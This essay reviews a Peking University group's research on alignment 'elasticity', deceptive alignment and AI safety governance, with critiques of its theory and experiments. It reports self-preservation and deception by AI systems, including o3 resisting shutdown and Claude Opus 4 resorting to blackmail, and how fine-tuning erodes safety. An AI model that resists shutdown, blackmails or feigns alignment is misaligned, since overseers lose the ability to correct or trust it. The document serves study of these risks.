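All of these methods depend on models retaining what they learn in alignment training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) is the group's main evidence that they may not. The paper won a best paper award at ACL, the leading conference in computational linguistics (Ji, Wang et al., 2025).

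Elasticity is the group's name for a trained language model's tendency to return towards its pre-training behaviour when trained further. It has two forms, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behaviour, so moving it away is harder than moving it back. Rebound means that an aligned model returns quickly when trained in the opposite direction, and more quickly the further alignment had moved it.

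### The model as a compressor

The theory starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. A program can store a word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that word. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training a model to predict its data better is therefore the same as training it to compress that data better.

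Now suppose that one model of limited size must compress three datasets at once: the pre-training data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and some later data D₃. In the theory, the probability that the model gives to a piece of text is an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

The largest dataset dominates. The theorem describes what happens as a small amount of later data is added:

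change in fit to D₂ ≈ −k × change in fit to D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

Fit here means the compression rate, adjusted to make the datasets comparable, and a lower rate is better. The formula holds only up to a constant factor. With a million pre-training examples and a thousand alignment examples, k is 1,000, so an improvement of 0.0001 in the fit to the pre-training data comes with a loss of roughly 0.1 in the fit to the alignment data. Real ratios can be much larger. TinyLlama, one of the models in the experiments, was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, while the alignment sets held at most 10,000 examples.

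Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. The small alignment dataset is the soft spring, so the same pull stretches it more than the stiff one.

### Problems with the theorem

The theorem needs several strong assumptions. One is that probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. The researchers call this the main limitation of their theory.

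A bigger problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The formula therefore ignores the order of training, which strongly affects what a model forgets. Suppose refusals make up 90% of a thousand alignment answers and 0.1% of a million pieces of pre-training text. The weighted average gives a refusal a probability of about 0.2%. Real aligned models refuse far more often, because alignment comes last and because they respond to the particular question.

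The proof in *Language Models Resist Alignment* also has problems. According to the main text, the fit to the pre-training data improves while the fit to the alignment data gets worse, but in the appendix proof both changes have the same sign. The proof also drops terms about as large as the change it calculates for the pre-training data, so it doesn't establish whether that fit improves or worsens.

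Finally, the theorem compares two changes, but the experiments mostly measured only how fast alignment was lost. In the appendix's formula, this loss slows as the amount of pre-training data grows, but in the experiments it sped up. The theorem therefore can't be used to support the experimental results.

### What the experiments measured

To test resistance, the researchers trained Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets, one each for general instructions, truthfulness and safety. They saved three versions of each model during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later version was trained on the earlier version's answers.

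The consistency is striking, but the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. The two directions also used different text, so answers from an earlier version might have been easier to predict. The test measured a return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not all the way to the pre-trained model.

The rebound experiments used Llama2-7B and the smaller Gemma-2B. The models learned to continue film reviews positively in one task and to answer safely in the other. They trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of the desired behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. A classifier scored the reviews, and the cost model from Safe RLHF scored the safety of the answers. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour began the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed near the score of the original pre-trained model.

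Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first. Versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on more data also fell faster at first, in the range from 2 to 3 trillion tokens and, on the film reviews, from 0.1 to 1 trillion. The researchers also found rebound on the film reviews in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, as well as when they used DPO for the second stage and when they taught negative reviews before positive ones.

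### Elasticity or ordinary forgetting?

Neural networks commonly lose earlier skills when they learn something new, because the new training changes parameters that the old skills depended on. Most of the rebound results also fit this explanation. Training a model on the opposite of what it has just learned would undo that learning even if the model had no tendency to return to its pre-trained behavior. A model with a higher score can also drop further, and its predictions are further from the new examples, so each example changes it more. Larger models tend to learn faster from the same number of examples, which could explain why they lost their alignment faster.

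The point where the decline slows is better evidence for elasticity. If the models were only learning the opposite behaviour, there would be no obvious reason for the decline to slow near the pre-trained model's score. But learning curves usually flatten with time, so this evidence is only suggestive. A cleaner test would train aligned models on unrelated data and measure whether they moved towards the pre-trained model in particular.

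Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, came close to doing this. They fine-tuned aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on harmless instructions, comparing examples with large gradients, which would change the model's parameters most, to examples with moderate gradients. After training on the large-gradient examples, the Llama model complied with 15.1% of harmful requests, up from 3.2%, compared with only 4.9% after training on the moderate ones.

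They also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's output was from that of the aligned and pre-trained versions. The large-gradient examples left the Llama model at a distance of 0.51 from the pre-trained version and 0.14 from the aligned one. With moderate examples, the distances were 0.68 and 0.06. Qwen showed the same pattern. The models that lost more safety had moved closer to their pre-trained versions, as elasticity predicts, although the Llama model remained much closer to its aligned version.

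Bach and colleagues say only that this is consistent with elasticity. When they checked whether large-gradient examples pushed the parameters back towards their pre-training values, they found modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer and none in the middle layers. They also found a simpler contributing cause, which is that many of the large-gradient examples called for very short answers, while the aligned models had learned to write long ones. Training the models to answer briefly might disturb other learned behaviours, including refusals. Neither study tested whether alignment fades faster than an unrelated skill taught with the same amount of data.

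The finding that further training can weaken alignment even when the data are harmless is better supported than the theory, and it applies to anyone who adapts an open model. It is less clear how strongly elasticity affects the leading models of 2026. The group ran simple fine-tuning on older open models with a few thousand examples, and tested its largest model only on film reviews. Developers now train their models for much longer after pre-training. By the group's reasoning, more alignment data should make the ratio k smaller, but larger models and more pre-training data should make the rebound stronger. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

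### From drifting back to deception

In April 2025, Ji (2025) connected elasticity to deceptive alignment in *Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, a short talk for the AI-safety organization FAR.AI. Deceptive alignment means that an AI system pretends to share its designers' aims so that they will trust it and not retrain it or shut it down. Ji asked what causes this behaviour and used the spring comparison to answer. The published summary of the talk is more definite and describes deceptive behaviour emerging as models return to their pre-training state.

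The evidence doesn't support that step. Ji presented no experiment linking drift to deception, and the ACL paper mentions deceptive alignment only as a possible future risk. A model can drift back without any aim or awareness of who is watching, and it would then misbehave openly. Deception requires a model to behave well when it expects scrutiny and differently when it doesn't. To establish a link, researchers would have to show that models with a stronger rebound also change their behaviour more when they believe nobody is monitoring them.

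Ji's proposals don't depend on the connection. He suggested reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, and noted that a weaker model can catch important problems in a stronger one. He also asked whether developers could treat deception as a constraint during training, much as Safe RLHF does with harm. That would need a reliable way to score deception, and he left open how to detect it.

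## The alignment survey and Yang's public positions on AI safety

Ji's interest in deception goes back at least to the group's survey of alignment research. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the field, from training methods to international governance, and lists deception among the ways an AI system can go wrong. They posted the survey in October 2023 and later published it in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The February 2024 version has 24 authors, with Yang as the corresponding author.

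### The argument for alignment

The survey starts from the claim that AI systems increasingly affect society, and that much of the danger comes from systems that behave in ways people don't intend. In the worst case, people lose control of their own future. For that to happen, developers would have to build systems smarter than people, the systems would have to pursue large-scale goals, those goals would have to conflict with human values, and people would have to lose control as a result. Ji and colleagues call the likelihoods "non-trivial" but don't estimate them. They cite a poll in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction, and they warn that such answers may depend on the wording of the question.

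"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" traces most misalignment to two kinds of failure. In reward hacking, the system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, because the score measures the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns the wrong goal even though the score may be fine. For example, researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent could still navigate the level skillfully, but it often ran straight to the end instead of collecting the coin.

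### The four aims: RICE

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alignment, so Ji and colleagues describe it through four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE).

The assistant is robust if it keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. For example, it should refuse to name a lethal dose for someone who wants to poison a patient, even if they present the request as a scene from a novel.

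Interpretability means that people can understand how a system reaches its decisions, and that the reasons it gives are true. If the assistant gives poor kidney function as its reason for a low dose, then kidney function should be what lowered the dose. If it actually copied the previous patient's dose, it does not meet this requirement, even if the dose is right.

A controllable system lets people direct it, correct it and switch it off. The hospital assistant is controllable in this sense if it stops when a doctor overrides it. In its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, describes a real failure. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, despite an instruction to allow it.

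Ethicality means respecting moral standards and social norms. An assistant that takes equal care with every patient meets this aim in at least one respect. It would fail if it gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated, and Ji and colleagues warn that language models may do this.

These aims can conflict. A perfectly controllable assistant would obey a manager who told it to ration drugs by patients' wealth, which most people would consider unethical. Ji and colleagues put the aims in no particular order and call them intermediate objectives, so RICE has no rule for choosing between them.

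### The alignment cycle

The survey also divides alignment into two halves that feed into each other. Forward alignment takes a set of requirements and produces a trained system. Part of it is learning from feedback, which includes RLHF and the group's own Safe RLHF. A major difficulty is scalable oversight, meaning how to give good feedback on work too complex for people to judge.

The rest of forward alignment is learning under distribution shift, which means keeping a system aligned when its inputs differ from its training data. The system itself can cause this shift, as when a recommendation algorithm gradually changes what its users like. Developers can widen the training data, for example by adding prompts designed to provoke bad answers, or change the algorithm so that what the system learns carries over better to new situations.

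Backward alignment checks whether the system is aligned in practice and then revises the requirements for the next round. It consists of assurance, which includes safety tests, deliberate attacks on the model and attempts to understand its internal workings, and governance, which includes government regulation, developers' own policies and outside audits. Safe RLHF's three rounds of training, with attacks on the model between rounds, were a small version of this cycle.

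Checks are necessary partly because training can make some problems worse. Ji and colleagues cite tests in which RLHF made models more likely to suggest seeking power. In his 2025 talk, Ji added that models may resist shutdown more as developers apply more RLHF.

### Problems with the scheme

Ji and colleagues want checks and rules at every stage, including before training starts. The word "backward" is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests work that happens after training.

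Many researchers use an older division between outer alignment, which means giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to follow that objective. Critics complain that people use these terms to mean different things. Ji and colleagues offer learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift as approximate replacements that correspond more clearly to what developers do.

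The new boundary is blurry too, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless gives a detailed but harmful answer. If annotators would have marked it down, the feedback was sound and the model failed to apply it to a new case. If annotators had been rewarding detail so generously that they would have marked it up, the feedback was at fault. The answer is the same in both cases, so developers might struggle to tell which problem to fix.

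Further training is harder to place because it changes the model itself, while Ji and colleagues define distribution shift in terms of changes in a system's inputs. The group described elasticity, which concerns what happens when a model is changed in this way, only after the survey first appeared. Anyone with a copy of an open model can train it further, long after its developer has finished testing, so the problem falls at least partly under the governance of open models, which the survey lists as unsolved.

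Including governance also makes alignment a very broad idea. Ji and colleagues chart which of four aims each type of work serves, and they give every type of governance the highest rating on all four. These ratings may be right, but they don't help a government decide whether to spend money on audits or regulation.

### Whose values count?

Ji and colleagues define ethicality partly as following "global moral standards", but they accept that people may not share consistent values across cultures. They point to research that looks for common ground, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's surveys in 20 countries, which identified ten values that people recognize everywhere. They also mention social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

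Even a universal list of values would leave most disputes open, because people who share values can rank them differently. Schwartz's list includes both security and self-direction, and someone's view of an unauthorized protest depends a lot on which they put first. The annotation guide for PKU-SafeRLHF classes such protests as harmful, which puts security ahead of self-direction. Developers who accept ethicality as a goal agree that values matter, but the people who write the labelling rules still decide whose values to apply.

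The group attempts an answer in its 2026 ACL paper, in which language models negotiate on behalf of different cultures until they reach a Nash equilibrium. This is better than letting one group of annotators decide for everybody, but a stable agreement isn't necessarily fair. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide a prize or get nothing. A 90/10 split is just as stable as an equal one, because in both cases neither person can do better by changing their demand alone.

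The other difficulty is that a model representing a culture has learned about it from text, which may reflect some of its members much better than others. The group's finding that the distance between cultures narrowed is therefore about models. To find out whether people would accept the compromises, the researchers would have to ask them.

### The survey of AI deception

In 2023, Ji and colleagues had to take some of their evidence for deception from unusual sources, such as simulated organisms that evolved to recognize when they were being tested and reproduced more slowly during the tests. Two years later there was much more evidence from language models, and the group published a separate survey on deception, *AI Deception* (2025). The researchers define deception as causing false beliefs in others in order to benefit from them. Like the alignment survey, *AI Deception* is organized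 as a cycle, half of it on how deception emerges and half on how to detect and reduce it. The researchers argue that deception emerges when a system has an incentive to deceive, the ability to do so and a trigger, such as a gap in supervision. Unlike drift back towards pre-training behaviour, this explains why a model might behave differently when nobody is checking.

### What Yang has signed

The best evidence of Yang's position on extreme risks comes from texts he co-wrote or co-signed. A signature shows he was willing to support a text as a whole, but not which parts he proposed or whether he would have taken a stronger position on his own.

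The alignment survey is the earliest of these texts, and the one Yang had most influence over. As its corresponding author, he put his name to the view that AI could threaten human survival and that countries need to coordinate their response. The survey treats the open release of highly capable models as an unresolved question, although Yang's own group publishes its code and data.

Yang also has a participant profile from the 2023 Singapore Conference on AI, an international meeting of experts. He was therefore involved in these discussions early, but taking part doesn't commit him to a policy.

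He went further in March 2024, when he signed the statement from the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing. These meetings bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The signatories asked for red lines prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

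In September 2024, Yang signed a second statement in Venice, at a meeting co-hosted by the Berggruen Institute. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and wanted countries to cooperate on it even while competing elsewhere. They asked for international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers of advanced systems, and more funding for safety research. Some of the funding would go to verification, which means checking whether a developer's or government's safety claims are true. These proposals are close to what the alignment survey calls assurance and governance. Yang's signature is the clearest evidence that he supports cooperation between China and the West on AI safety.

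IDAIS has published two more statements, but Yang is confirmed as a signatory only of the Beijing and Venice statements. The signatories in Shanghai in July 2025 warned that some AI systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify. They also called for systems that are safe by design.

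The London meeting of April 2026 focused on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological harm. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports the signatories' warning that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. This warning is unusually specific for a joint statement, and it should be possible to check it by spring 2027.

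### Has any of this influenced Chinese policy?

Yang's group may have influenced an earlier CAICT report on AI safety, published in November 2025. The report lists "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. Yang's group had proposed an "alignment resistance mechanism" in *Language Models Resist Alignment* the year before. CAICT advises the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and helps write national AI standards, so it would matter if the report borrowed the idea from the group.

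But it is unconfirmed whether the November report cites the group. AI Safety in China gives no source for the phrase. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, mentions one Peking University finding in the report, about a prompt that made DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly, but doesn't link it to Yang's group. The matching wording is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the English phrase is a translation. Three of Concordia's staff co-authored the alignment survey, so the staff know the group's work well and might have chosen a familiar term. CAICT could also have meant other research on models that resist retraining or shutdown.

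Even if the group did supply the idea, CAICT ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as only a medium-to-low priority, because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely soon. It still recommended long-term monitoring. It also observed that foreign safety tests tend to look for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. PKU-SafeRLHF's categories for national security and public order fit the Chinese pattern, although the statements Yang signed are about frontier risks.

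There is better evidence that officials' advisers noticed the joint statements. CAICT's 2026 report describes both the Venice and Shanghai texts, including the warning about catastrophic risks and the call for red lines. But it gives them only a short passage and describes attention shifting from large-scale risks to the problems companies face when they use AI.

A November 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, a forum organized by China's lead AI regulator, has more in common with the statements. Around 40 Chinese and international experts proposed a system centred on the United Nations, with shared early warnings and emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments or stop a model's deployment. The report also covers more ordinary harms, such as a 118% rise in AI-driven deepfakes in 2024. According to AI Safety in China, the proposals could influence the regulator,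 but official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. That suggests the experts were well ahead of the political leadership on AI.

### What joint statements achieve

Sceptics doubt that a shared text reflects shared concerns. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the growing Western belief that Chinese views on AI safety are converging with Western ones. Its main example is a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The Chinese word in the pledge, *anquan*, can mean both safety and security, so a signatory might be thinking of runaway AI, data leaks or forbidden political content. This criticism concerns company pledges. It applies to some extent to any bilingual statement, but less to the Beijing text, which lists the dangerous abilities individually.

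In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) of Tsinghua University argues more broadly that the apparent agreement among scientists and policymakers at conference after conference hides a deeper problem in how the world governs AI.

The IDAIS statements lend this some support. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit systems that could deceive their creators. Sixteen months later, the Shanghai signatories wrote that existing systems were already undermining their creators' control. CAICT's 2026 report cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faced being shut down and resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Developers had apparently built the kind of system the Beijing signatories wanted to ban, and the signatories' statement gave nobody the power to stop them.

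Defenders can reply that scientists cannot give such power, and that statements work by giving officials ideas they can use later. After both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organizers say officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, though they have an obvious reason to say so. Even company pledges can lead to something more concrete. CAICT, which drafted the December 2024 pledge, reports that 22 companies have signed it and that 18 published accounts of their safety practices in July 2025.

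Chinese scientists also debate AI's dangers among themselves, so they aren't simply telling foreigners what they want to hear. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it silly to assume that China has no such debate, and blames the assumption on people who don't read Chinese. Some of this debate has produced institutions, such as the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the association as a pivotal step for the country's governance of advanced AI, although it faces obstacles at home and growing tension abroad.

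Scientists' warnings have also reached Chinese legal debate. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited leading AI scientists when he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the central government suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. The Beijing statement carried no such power. But Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars don't yet agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.
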